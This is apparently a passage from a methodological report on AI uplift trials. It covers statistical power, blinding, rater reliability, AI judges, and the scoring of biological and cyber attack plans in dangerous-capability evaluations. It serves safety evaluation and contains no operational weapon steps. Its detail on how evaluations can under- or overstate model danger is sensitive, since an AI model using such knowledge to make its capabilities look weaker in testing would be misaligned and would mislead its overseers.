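The result is more secure than the explanation for it. In 2024 the researchers thought that weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the difference to which advice people chose to follow, because neither their questions nor the AI's answers seemed to account for it. A chatbot might suggest both cutting prices, which could hurt a struggling shop, and adding a product that customers want, and choosing between them takes judgement. Entrepreneurs also have to put the advice into practice, whereas a copywriter can just submit the AI's answer.

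In much laboratory work, a chatbot's instructions are useful only to someone who can carry them out and notice when they are wrong. Such work is less like writing a press release, so we shouldn't assume that novices gain most from AI help with it just because weaker writers gained most from help with writing.

### How many participants a skill comparison needs

Tests for interactions need many more people than tests of an average effect. If half the participants are strong and half are weak, the standard error of the difference between their gains is twice that of the average effect. Each group has only half the people, which multiplies the standard error of its gain by √2, and subtracting one group's estimate from the other's multiplies it by √2 again.

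The invented product-description trial had 200 people and an average effect of 0.4 SD, with a standard error of 0.14. The standard error for a difference between weak and strong writers would be 0.28, so the confidence interval would extend 0.55 SD on either side of the estimate. If weak writers gained 0.5 SD and strong writers 0.3 SD, the trial would usually fail to detect the 0.2 SD difference. Detecting it as reliably as the average effect would take 3,200 people, 16 times as many.

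Finding no difference between skill groups is therefore often uninformative. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) tested whether skilled users benefit more from adapting their prompts to a better model, and found no significant interaction. According to the paper, there may be a modest effect that the design was too weak to detect.

Researchers can get more statistical power from the same number of participants by recruiting more people from the extremes of skill and fewer from the middle, and by using the full pre-test score instead of splitting participants into a low and a high half. They should also name in advance the one or two comparisons that matter. Even if the AI helps everybody equally, 20 unplanned comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold will produce one false positive on average.

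### Novices, experts and danger

We can learn little about who gains most on dangerous tasks from trials with small skill groups. In the wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues planned their subgroup tests in advance and found no sign that the effect of AI depended on reasoning ability (p = 0.90) or on earlier experience with biology (p = 0.27) or language models (p = 0.12). But the control arm had only 76 people. With an AI arm of the same size and success rates near 50%, the confidence interval for the difference in AI's effect between two halves of the participants would extend about 32 percentage points either way. The participants were also all novices, so even those with the most biology experience had little.

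RAND's cyber trial included a wider range of skill. AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 13 percentage points more among novices than among technical participants. If half of the participants were novices and about half of each group succeeded, the interval for that difference would run from roughly −18 to +44 points. Zhang and colleagues gave their two groups of novices different tasks, so nobody can compare the groups' gains.

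Danger depends on the level people reach as well as on how much they gain, so even a precise estimate of the interaction between skill and AI access would not settle which group is more dangerous. Suppose a harmful task requires a score of 80, and AI raises novices from 10 to 50 and experts from 70 to 85. Only the experts can now do the task, even though novices gained 40 points and experts gained 15.

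Some people who work on biosecurity regard novice trials as a late warning. They expect experts to reach dangerous ability first, because experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, people with some training may have been getting dangerous help for a long time. Past attackers often had training too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its biological weapons, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the American anthrax attacks of 2001.

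Others put more weight on novices because there are so many of them. One deliberately crude calculation assumes that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That is about 300 people in a United States of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as a novice's for the two groups to add equally to the risk. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to do harm and would do equal harm if they succeeded. Either assumption could be wrong, and an expert's attack would probably do more harm.

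Researchers also ran novice trials to find out what untrained people can do without AI. Specialists disagreed about whether a lack of hands-on experience would stop them, and the control arm provides direct evidence.

Both arguments are sound. Expert trials are better for early warning, while novice trials help to estimate how many people could become dangerous. A developer that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards will probably act too late. More trials are most needed with people between these two groups, who have a degree in biology or chemistry and a little laboratory experience. They far outnumber senior virologists and may lack only a few pieces of knowledge that a chatbot could supply.

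Experts are harder to study than novices because they are scarce and expensive, and a researcher with three years of experience may differ greatly from one with twenty. Experts may also complete the task without AI, which leaves no room for their success rate to rise, so an expert trial needs harder tasks or a measure such as completion time. Despite these difficulties, Anthropic has tested its models with PhD biologists.

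A crossover design reduces the problem of differences between experts. Each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of them start with AI. Compared with an ordinary two-arm trial, the number of people needed for the same precision falls to a fraction

(1 − r) ÷ 2

where r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. If r is 0.6, the fraction is 0.2, so 20 experts give as much information as 100. The saving depends on experts not carrying over much of what they learn from the AI to a later task without it, because that would make the uplift look too small. Researchers can check by comparing the experts' first tasks alone, as in an ordinary trial, though with 20 people that comparison would reveal only a very large problem.

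## Blinding participants and raters

People in an uplift trial usually know whether they have a chatbot, and knowing can change how they work. Medical researchers avoid this problem by blinding patients. They give the control arm a pill that looks like the drug, so nobody can tell who received which. In an uplift trial, researchers might want to blind four groups of people.

| Group | How knowing the arm can bias the result | Can researchers blind them? |
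|---|---|---|
| Participants | They try harder, give up sooner or take more risks | Almost never, if only one arm has a chatbot |
| Raters | They mark work up or down because they think AI helped | Yes, unless the work itself reveals the arm |
| Staff who run the sessions | They encourage one arm or give it more help | Rarely, because they can see the screens |
| Analysts | They choose exclusions and methods that favour the result they expect | Usually |

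Analysts are the easiest to blind. A colleague renames the arms A and B and keeps the key until the team has settled the exclusions and the main calculations. The analysts' data file must leave out chatbot conversations, because only one arm has them. A very large effect may still reveal which arm is which. Staff can rarely be blinded, but they can follow a script, supervise both arms equally and record every question they answer. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues regard blinding raters and analysts as only a partial solution, because participants still have expectations.

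### What participants know

Chatbot trials cannot use a placebo, because anyone who types a message can see whether a useful answer comes back. Their results can therefore include an expectancy effect, which is a change in performance caused by participants' beliefs about the AI rather than by what it does.

Participants' beliefs about AI can bias the result in either direction. People with AI may persevere because they expect to succeed, or check their work less because they trust the AI. People without it may be disappointed and stop early, or be determined to show that they can manage alone. If disappointment had cut the control arm's success rate in the invented product-description trial from 20% to 15%, the risk ratio would have been 2 instead of 1.5, although the chatbot was no more useful.

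Knowing that AI is involved can also change how people work. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which people edited research abstracts written by a person or an AI. The experiment randomized whether these editors were told the source. Among editors with at least a master's degree, those who knew that an abstract came from an AI reworked whole passages less (down 16.1%) and replaced words and phrases more (up 18.8%). Less educated editors showed no such pattern.

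Researchers can limit disappointment by not telling the control arm that other participants have AI. The consent form can truthfully say that participants will receive different tools. This works less well in a trial that blocks chatbots for weeks, because participants may guess from the ban what the study is about.

Blinding participants is more realistic when both arms have a chatbot, as in METR's comparison of an older and a newer model. Researchers can put both models behind the same interface and hide their names. Frequent users may still recognize a model from its speed or style.

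### How much belief alone changes performance

Some researchers isolate the effect of belief by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would read their stress levels through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles. In the second of their two experiments, 75 people each attempted 40 puzzles with this sham AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about three more with the AI. They solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without it, a difference of 0.4 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. The first experiment, which compared separate groups, also found no significant effect on puzzles solved. People who expected to do well solved more puzzles, but this may only mean that they already knew they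 were good at them.

*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a small effect from a sham AI. Its 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen. Some had read that the AI improved performance, and others that it made performance worse and raised stress, yet both groups expected to do better with it. When the AI was supposedly on, average response time was 604 milliseconds rather than 611, and accuracy was 90.07% rather than 89.35%. Practice made a bigger difference, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed the story. The speed-up didn't depend on how much people had believed it, which casts some doubt on belief as the explanation.

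*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) used a more elaborate deception. The researchers asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They told the students that AI was correcting the cursor's movements in one round and using signals from a sensor under the hand in another, and staged a setup error to make the story credible. Expected performance rose from 3.61 to about 5.6 on a 7-point scale, but a combined measure of speed and accuracy barely changed, from 5.54 to 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second. Nobody suspected the deception, and many described the fake cursor correction as smoother or faster. The study was too small to reliably detect effects below medium size.

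In these experiments, participants' beliefs changed their expectations far more than their performance, so expectancy alone is unlikely to explain a gain as large as the 0.45 SD in Noy and Zhang's writing trial. But participants only clicked on targets for a few minutes, so perseverance had little chance to affect the results. It could matter a great deal in a long laboratory or hacking task.

Two other findings suggest that belief could matter more in a dangerous-capability trial. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* describes a card game in which 27 people believed that an AI-controlled device was improving their thinking. Most thought it had helped, and they took greater risks. Beliefs can also affect the help people get from a real chatbot. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the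 same chatbot responded differently to users depending on what researchers had led them to expect of it. A person who expects expert help may ask harder questions and get more useful answers, an effect that experiments with a sham AI cannot measure.

### A placebo arm in a trial about danger

A placebo arm could help show whether people succeeded because the model gave them knowledge or because having it gave them confidence. The nearest thing to a placebo chatbot is a weak model that researchers present as a powerful one. Unlike a sugar pill, it might give participants some useful help or waste days of their time with bad advice. A participant who knows current chatbots would probably also notice within minutes that the model was weak.

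The ethical problems are worse in a wet lab than in the sham experiments. Kosch and colleagues deceived people about word puzzles for less than an hour, then told them the truth and let them withdraw their data. In a wet lab, someone who wrongly trusts a weak model could have an accident, and the card-game result suggests that false confidence makes people less careful. Letting people withdraw their data is a reasonable protection, but it may make the arms unequal if those who feel most foolish are the ones who withdraw.

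A less deceptive design gives everyone in the AI arm the same real model and randomizes only how enthusiastically researchers describe it, using true statements in both versions. This design needs many people. In the invented writing trial, if the 100 people in the AI arm were split into two groups of 50, the confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.8 points either way, which is as large as the chatbot's entire effect.

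A placebo arm is therefore a poor use of scarce laboratory places. Researchers can study the effect of expectations separately and cheaply, using short, harmless computer tasks. In the main trial, they can ask all participants how well they expect to do with and without AI, both before assignment and again afterwards, and record when each person stops working. If the control arm quits much earlier at steps where the AI arm also made no progress, discouragement is a likely cause.

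### How an AI label changes ratings

Raters are easier to blind than participants, and there is good evidence that blinding them matters. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, in which readers judged the same creative writing less favourably when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it. The readers saw poems or stories by ChatGPT, randomly labelled as the work of an AI or a person. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* gives the average drop as 6.2%, in experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024. Describing the work as a human-AI collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty.

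The label had a clearer effect on readers' opinions of the writing than on their behavior. In one experiment with 864 readers, described in the paper's *Online Appendix*, the label did not significantly affect whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample.

Texts from an uplift trial are often part human and part AI. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people wrote essays and stories with different kinds of AI help, and other people reviewed them. Disclosing the help lowered quality ratings, especially when the AI had generated some of the content.

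*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller study, found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Its 254 readers each saw one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating on a 7-point scale was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no author line. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the human and AI labels is about −0.24 to 0.64 points. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.29 points, well inside that range, so the study doesn't contradict the larger one. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story if it had an AI label, but AI enthusiasts were not. The size of the bias may therefore depend on which raters a trial recruits.

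If raters in the invented writing trial knew which texts came from the AI arm and marked them down by the same 6.2%, that arm's average would fall from 6.4 points to 6.0, halving the measured uplift. In a dangerous-capability trial where experts grade written plans, this error would make the model look safer than it is.

### When the writing reveals the arm

Removing the labels does not blind raters who can recognize AI writing by its style. Raj told PsyPost in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that some research finds people have trouble telling AI-generated creative work from human work in some settings. Todasco and Cesare's study provides indirect evidence of this. Readers guessed that a story with a human author's name took 148 minutes to write, one with an AI label 6 minutes, and one with no author line 75 minutes. Many readers therefore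 probably assumed that a person had written the story with no author line.

Raters in a trial are more likely to spot AI writing than someone who reads a single story, because they may grade dozens of answers to the same question. If half of those answers come from the same model, raters will start to notice repeated openings and phrases. Raters who use chatbots every day may notice sooner.

Raters can bias the result even if they recognize AI-assisted texts only some of the time. Suppose they suspect AI in 70% of the AI arm's texts and 20% of the control arm's, and take off 0.4 points each time. The AI arm then loses 0.28 points on average and the control arm 0.08, so an uplift of 0.8 points is measured as 0.6.

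Researchers can check how well raters were blinded by asking them to guess which arm each text came from after they have scored it. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for AI. In a trial with equal arms, guesses that are right about half the time suggest that blinding worked. A higher rate is harder to interpret, because raters may assume that the better texts had AI help. To measure directly how believing a text had AI help affects its score, researchers can put a random "AI-assisted" or "unassisted" label on copies of some texts and send them to extra raters. This requires more grading and some deception, which researchers should explain to the raters afterwards.

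Standardizing the format removes some of the clues that AI helped write a text. Researchers can convert every text to plain type, strip out headings and bullet points, and set a narrow word limit for the task. But clear layout may be part of what the AI contributed, in which case removing it removes real uplift. Formatting changes also leave any clues in the wording, and having another AI rewrite every text would destroy much of what the trial is meant to compare.

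Each rater should receive texts from both arms in random order. If one rater grades only the AI arm and another only the control arm, a difference in strictness between them will look like an effect of AI. However, mixed batches make the contrast in style between the arms easier to see. Spreading the work over more raters, with fewer texts each, gives them less chance to learn the style, but the trial has to train and pay more people.

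The best protection is an outcome that depends little on opinion, such as whether code passes a test or, as in the 2025 wet-lab trial, what an instrument detects in a coded sample. Such measures can be expensive and often cover only part of what matters, since they can't measure qualities such as whether a story is moving.

### When people know that an AI will judge them

Participants' beliefs about the raters can matter too. AI judges are tempting because they are cheap. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $11.67 to have ChatGPT grade all the texts in their experiment and $6,480 to have three graduate students grade them.

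In an online study in November 2024, 208 people were asked to write captions for 20 pictures. At random, some were told that ChatGPT would judge the results and others that a graduate student would, and each person knew of only one kind of judge. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its picture, so people who thought their judge was more lenient had no reason to work less.

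| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Human graders' grade (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The evidence that people worked differently is stronger than the evidence that they worked worse. The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. Among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader preferred those written for a human, by 0.12 to 0.21 SD. But whether people wrote for a human or ChatGPT affected caption length, so the length-adjusted comparison is no longer between the groups as randomized.

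Pasting is only a rough sign of outside help, but it matters for uplift trials because pasted text may come from a chatbot. Expecting an AI judge could therefore increase contamination in the control arm. Researchers should tell both arms the same thing about who will judge their work. They should also have people grade at least some of it, so that participants can truthfully be told a person may read what they write.

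### Is expectation a bias or part of real use?

Paskov and colleagues leave open whether researchers should remove the effect of expectations or accept it as part of realistic AI use. The answer depends on what the trial is meant to show.

If the claim is about a model, for instance that its knowledge of biology helps novices, participants' expectation that the model will help is a source of bias. A weaker model with the same reputation would boost their confidence just as much. The best test of such a claim is to compare two models behind the same interface, with their names hidden.

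If the claim is about users, such as that staff given a chatbot write better reports, the result should include the effect of their expectations. Staff will know they have the chatbot, which may make them more confident or careless. The effect could still change as the novelty wears off or as AI's reputation changes. Trials also need to measure users' performance directly, because users can misjudge it. Developers in METR's study felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

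Disappointment in the control arm is a bias in both cases, because people who work without AI outside a trial haven't just been randomly denied it.

Both kinds of claim matter for safety decisions. A developer choosing between two models, or deciding which knowledge to remove from one, needs to know what the model itself contributes. A developer estimating the danger after release should also count the confidence, because an attacker will know that the AI is there and may persist for longer because of it. Confidence might also persuade someone to attempt an attack, which an uplift trial cannot measure because the researchers ask every participant to try.

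## Rating the quality of the work

Blinding stops raters from favouring one arm, but they may still disagree about what good work is, or agree on scores that have little to do with whether the work would succeed. Automated tests can check code, but researchers have to decide who will judge an essay, an advertisement or a written plan, and how.

### Experts, rubrics and comparisons

Many studies of creativity use the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. It treats a piece as creative if people who know the field independently agree that it is. The researcher recruits judges with experience in the field, such as poets to judge poems, but doesn't define creativity for them or train them to agree. Each judge works alone, sees the pieces in a different random order, and rates them against one another instead of against an ideal. Judges also rate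 other qualities, such as technical skill, so the researcher can check that the creativity scores measure something separate. If the judges agree closely enough, the researcher uses the average of their creativity ratings as each piece's score.

The technique suits work with no right answer. But because judges score each piece relative to the others in its batch, a 5 in one trial doesn't mean the same as a 5 in another. Researchers who want to track progress between AI models would need to mix some old pieces into each new batch.

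A rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, makes scores easier to compare and shows which part of the work improved, but it gives credit only for what is on the list. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, lists a score of 0.77 on a long virology task, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 for two earlier models. Anthropic did not treat the drop as a loss of ability, because the new model's answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned points. That reading was cautious, but it implies that the earlier models may have earned some of their points by being wordy.

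In a paired comparison, a rater sees two texts and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than choosing between a 5 and a 6, and strict and lenient raters can make the same choices. A statistical model then turns the choices into scores. The common Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that text A beats text B at

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the scores of the two texts. If AI raises quality by 0.5 SD and quality follows a bell curve, a random text from the AI arm will be better than a random control text about 64% of the time. Comparing everything is expensive, since 200 texts form 19,900 pairs, although a sample of the pairs is usually enough. The bigger drawback is that the result is only relative. A plan could win every comparison and still be unworkable.

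Ordinary readers cost less than experts and are the right judges of work meant for them, but they may value different things, so the choice of raters can determine whether a trial finds a gain in quality. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Princeton in which teaching assistants were randomly given AI drafts of feedback on students' answers. Students who rated the feedback found it about equally useful with and without AI, but experts generally preferred the AI-assisted feedback because it was more specific.

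### How disagreement shrinks the measured effect

In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, the correlation between different graders' scores for the same text (inter-rater reliability) was about 0.44. About 44% of the variation in a single grader's scores therefore reflects differences between texts that graders agree on. The rest comes from personal taste, mood and mistakes.

These errors don't change the average gap between the arms in points, because they raise some scores and lower others. They do spread the scores out, which makes the SD larger and the effect in SDs smaller:

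measured effect = true effect × √reliability

If AI truly raises quality by 0.5 SD, a trial with one rater per text will show about 0.5 × √0.44 ≈ 0.33 SD.

Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel out. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters this is 1.32 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 0.70, and the measured effect rises to 0.5 × √0.70 ≈ 0.42 SD.

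| Raters per text | Reliability | Measured effect (true effect 0.5 SD) | Participants needed, compared with perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 SD | 2.3 times as many |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 SD | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.42 SD | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.45 SD | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.47 SD | 1.1 times |

Going from one rater to three reduces the number of participants needed by more than a third. This is well worth the extra grading when each participant spends days on a plan that an expert can grade in an hour, but less so when participants write for twenty minutes and grading takes ten. Beyond about five raters, the money is usually better spent on more participants.

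Two trials of equally useful AI systems can find different effects in SDs just because one used more raters. Researchers should therefore report the reliability of their scores, and give the effect in raw points as well as in SDs. Readers can then estimate the true effect in SDs by dividing the measured one by the square root of the reliability. This widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it can't make a result statistically significant if it wasn't already.

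Adding raters does not correct errors that they all make. In the Boston Consulting Group trial, graders gave high ratings to wrong recommendations, and more graders like them would only have agreed more reliably on the same mistake.

### Comparing ratings with consequences

Researchers can check whether raters are right by looking at what happens when people use the work. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) is the largest test of this kind and predates chatbots. In June and July 2021, the experiment randomly gave half of 480,948 people joining an online job marketplace a tool that suggested spelling, grammar and style corrections as they wrote their résumés.

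The assisted résumés had fewer errors, and the writers' chance of getting a job rose by 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). They did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so employers were probably responding to the writing. Employers rated the assisted writers they hired 8.84 out of 10 on average, almost the same as hires in the control arm. If employers had been using good writing only as a sign of ability, they would have overestimated the assisted writers, and their ratings should have been lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see what applicants could already do.

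Writing quality therefore affected a real decision, but there is no sign that the tool made anyone better at the job. We also cannot tell from the study how many of the new hires took work from other applicants.

A later study checked raters' scores against the public's behavior. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. A separate group of 1,168 ordinary Americans rated the ads on 7-point scales. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks.

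| Measure | Human-AI teams compared with human-human teams |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the text | 0.32 points higher |
| Rated quality of the image | 0.14 points lower |
| Raters' own likelihood of clicking | No clear difference (0.01 points lower) |
| Actual clicks per view on X | No clear difference (from about 6% lower to 4% higher) |

AI would have looked clearly beneficial in a trial that rated only the text and harmful in one that rated only the images. Neither result would have predicted how ads would perform on X, though the raters' guesses about whether they would click came closest.

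Each extra point in an ad's text rating went with about 3.5% more clicks, but the experiment did not randomize text quality, so something else about those ads may explain the link. At that rate, the human-AI teams' advantage of 0.32 points would mean about 1% more clicks, too little for even this experiment to detect. A gap that is easy to measure on a rating scale can make almost no practical difference, and researchers need evidence from outside the scale to tell which gaps matter.

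The study shows how an AI partner compares with a human one. Nobody worked alone, so it doesn't measure uplift over unaided work.

### AI judges

Language models can grade thousands of texts cheaply, but their scores may not match people's. Ju and Aral also had an AI rate the ads. It gave the human-AI teams higher marks for text and likely clicks, and found no difference in the images. The researchers were not surprised by this preference, since GPT-4o had helped make those ads. Anyone relying on the AI's ratings would have expected those ads to get more clicks, but they did not.

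*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) checked its AI judge more carefully. In the experiment, 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of them used an interface that also prompted them to set goals and break the task into parts. GPT-5.4 scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on each of seven qualities. Raters recruited online scored 117 of the briefs, with two raters per brief. Ten of those briefs served as examples for the judge, and the other 107 were used to test it.

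In an early round of scoring, headings and other formatting influenced the judge more than the human scores could explain. Briefs from the guided group had more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting and scored everything again.

The judge's new scores correlated at 0.66 with the average of two people's scores. That average is itself unreliable, so even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.78 if the raters agreed with each other as well as Noy and Zhang's graders did. A stricter statistic, which also penalizes a judge for scoring more generously than people or using less of the scale, was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.55).

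The judge was much worse at measuring the difference between the groups. On the 52 test briefs from the first task, human raters scored the guided group 0.44 points higher, while the judge scored it 0.07 points higher. The largest gap was on feasibility, where human raters scored the guided group 1.2 points higher and the judge scored the groups the same. Correlation mostly reflects how well a judge separates strong briefs from weak ones, so a judge can correlate well with human raters and still fail to detect what the treatment changed.

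The comparison is not quite fair, because only the human raters saw the briefs' formatting. But if neat headings had simply impressed them, they should have rated the guided group higher on everything, and they saw almost no difference in argument quality. The AI judge's low cost partly made up for its weakness, because it could rate all 594 briefs and detect a small advantage for the guided group. Kewenig and colleagues had too few human ratings to detect a difference that small.

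Both groups in that experiment used the same AI, so if the judge generally preferred AI prose, that would have affected both groups about equally. In an uplift trial, only one arm has AI, so the same preference would favor that arm.

Some studies rely on AI grades without checking them against human scores. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of four versions of an assistant, which ranged from frank to flattering. Only an AI graded the final emails, and its scores did not differ significantly between versions. Without human scores, readers cannot tell whether the four versions were equally helpful or the grader missed a difference. Asking the participants would not have settled this, because people in a companion study gave the frank version lower marks for respect and satisfaction, even though it was the best at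 sticking to correct answers when users pushed back.

Researchers who use an AI judge should therefore have people score a random sample of work from both arms. They should check how well the human and AI scores correlate and whether the two sets of scores give similar treatment effects. The judge should come from a different developer than the AI under study. For dangerous plans, where feasibility is the main concern, an AI judge should assist expert graders rather than replace them.

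### Scoring attack plans

Nobody can try out an attack plan to see whether it works, so uplift trials have to rely on graders' scores. Two early trials, published in 2024, established this approach. The models they tested are now long out of date, but their scoring methods are still instructive.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND formed 12 teams of three people. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts rated the feasibility of each team's plan on a nine-point scale. The plans scored poorly with or without a chatbot, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With so few teams, they were unlikely to find one unless AI had a very large effect. Comparing four plans with four others gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference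 is at least about 2.4 standard deviations.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports a larger trial that randomly assigned 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. For each of several tasks, graders scored the accuracy and completeness of the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. These differences were not statistically significant.

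Even a significant gain of 0.88 points would have been hard to interpret. It could have come from slightly fuller answers throughout, which might matter little, or from correct answers to the one question that had been holding people back. In similar trials run by Anthropic, people had up to two days to draft a plan, which biodefence experts graded against a rubric of key steps.

### When one wrong step ruins the plan

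It makes sense to score an essay by averaging the ratings of its parts, because a brief with a strong argument and a weak ending is still fairly good. Averaging works less well for a plan, because one wrong step can make all the others useless.

Suppose people have to plan an open-air film screening. The plan has ten essential steps, such as getting permission, hiring a projector and supplying power, and graders give each step up to 10 points. One plan is beautifully written and earns full marks for nine steps, but gets no points for power because its generator is too weak to run the projector. It scores 90 out of 100, even though the screening can't happen. Another plan is clumsy but adequate at every step, so the screening can go ahead, but it earns only 6 points per step, for a total of 60.

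The same problem affects comparisons between arms. In the table below, a step is either right or wrong, and a mistake on one step does not make a mistake on another more likely.

| What the AI does | Average share of steps right, without and with AI | Plans with all ten steps right, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a little with every step (70% to 80% right) | 70% → 80% | 2.8% → 10.7% |
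| Improves nine steps (70% to 95%) but usually gets the power supply wrong (70% to 5%) | 70% → 86% | 2.8% → 3.2% |
| Solves the power supply (5% to 95%) for organizers who already get the other steps 95% right | 86% → 95% | 3.2% → 60% |

The AI with the smallest effect on the average score makes success 19 times as likely, but a trial that reported only average scores would rank it as the least helpful of the three. The AI with the largest effect on the average barely changes the chance of success. The last row resembles the case of an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge.

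In practice, mistakes cluster because some people are consistently more careful than others. Complete plans are therefore more common than the table suggests, but the average can't show how common.

Fluent writing makes the problem worse, because a chatbot can fill every section of a plan with confident, well-organized text, and a tired grader may give partial credit for each section. Graders should check each essential step against a reference answer before judging the whole plan.

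### Counting fatal errors

Anthropic's more recent trials deal with part of this problem. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Participants used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, each marking an error that would ruin the whole procedure.

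| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average fatal errors (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control arm of six people who had only the internet, reportedly earning about 64% of the rubric's points compared with 37%. None of these protocols was complete, though 64% would be a passing grade for an essay. The best protocol had two fatal errors, and all but two of the protocols had at least four.

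The groups are too small to rank the models precisely. Opus 4.6 appears worse than Opus 4.5, but the people who used it had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while those with Opus 4.5 had four.

Anthropic had decided to call the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 fatal errors, or 10% of the 18 gates. An average is an awkward measure here because the danger comes from protocols with no fatal errors. If every gate carried an independent 10% risk of a fatal error, about 15% of protocols (0.9^18) would pass all 18. If errors clustered in a few people's work, a much higher share could pass with the same average. Researchers should report the share of protocols with no fatal errors alongside the average, and say which gates people failed. If everyone fails at the same gate, a model that solves it could change the result suddenly.

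In two other exercises, experts instead looked for any flaw that would stop a plan from working. In the first, ten biologists each designed a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview, and the experts judged none of the plans both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic later had five teams of three do similar work with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but the experts found critical gaps in every plan. Neither exercise had a control arm that could show how much the model had contributed.

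Searching for fatal flaws also changes how graders' opinions should be combined. If each grader notices a fatal error 70% of the time, a single grader would pass 30% of fatally flawed plans. With three graders working independently, any of whom could reject a plan, fewer than 3% would pass. But this rule would also reject more sound plans. If each grader wrongly rejected 5% of them, the three together would reject 14%. In a trial about danger, every sound plan rejected makes the model look safer. Graders should therefore work alone first, then discuss each suspected error and agree on whether it is real.

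Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from very few experts. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that experts developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of the three chemists, two gave the model a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable expert) and one gave it a 0. The chemists' average is 2, a rating none of them gave, and their median of 3 does not reflect the 0. Each expert also rated their own session, so a low score could come from a strict rater, a hard scenario or poor prompting. Having several experts score the same saved sessions would separate these explanations.

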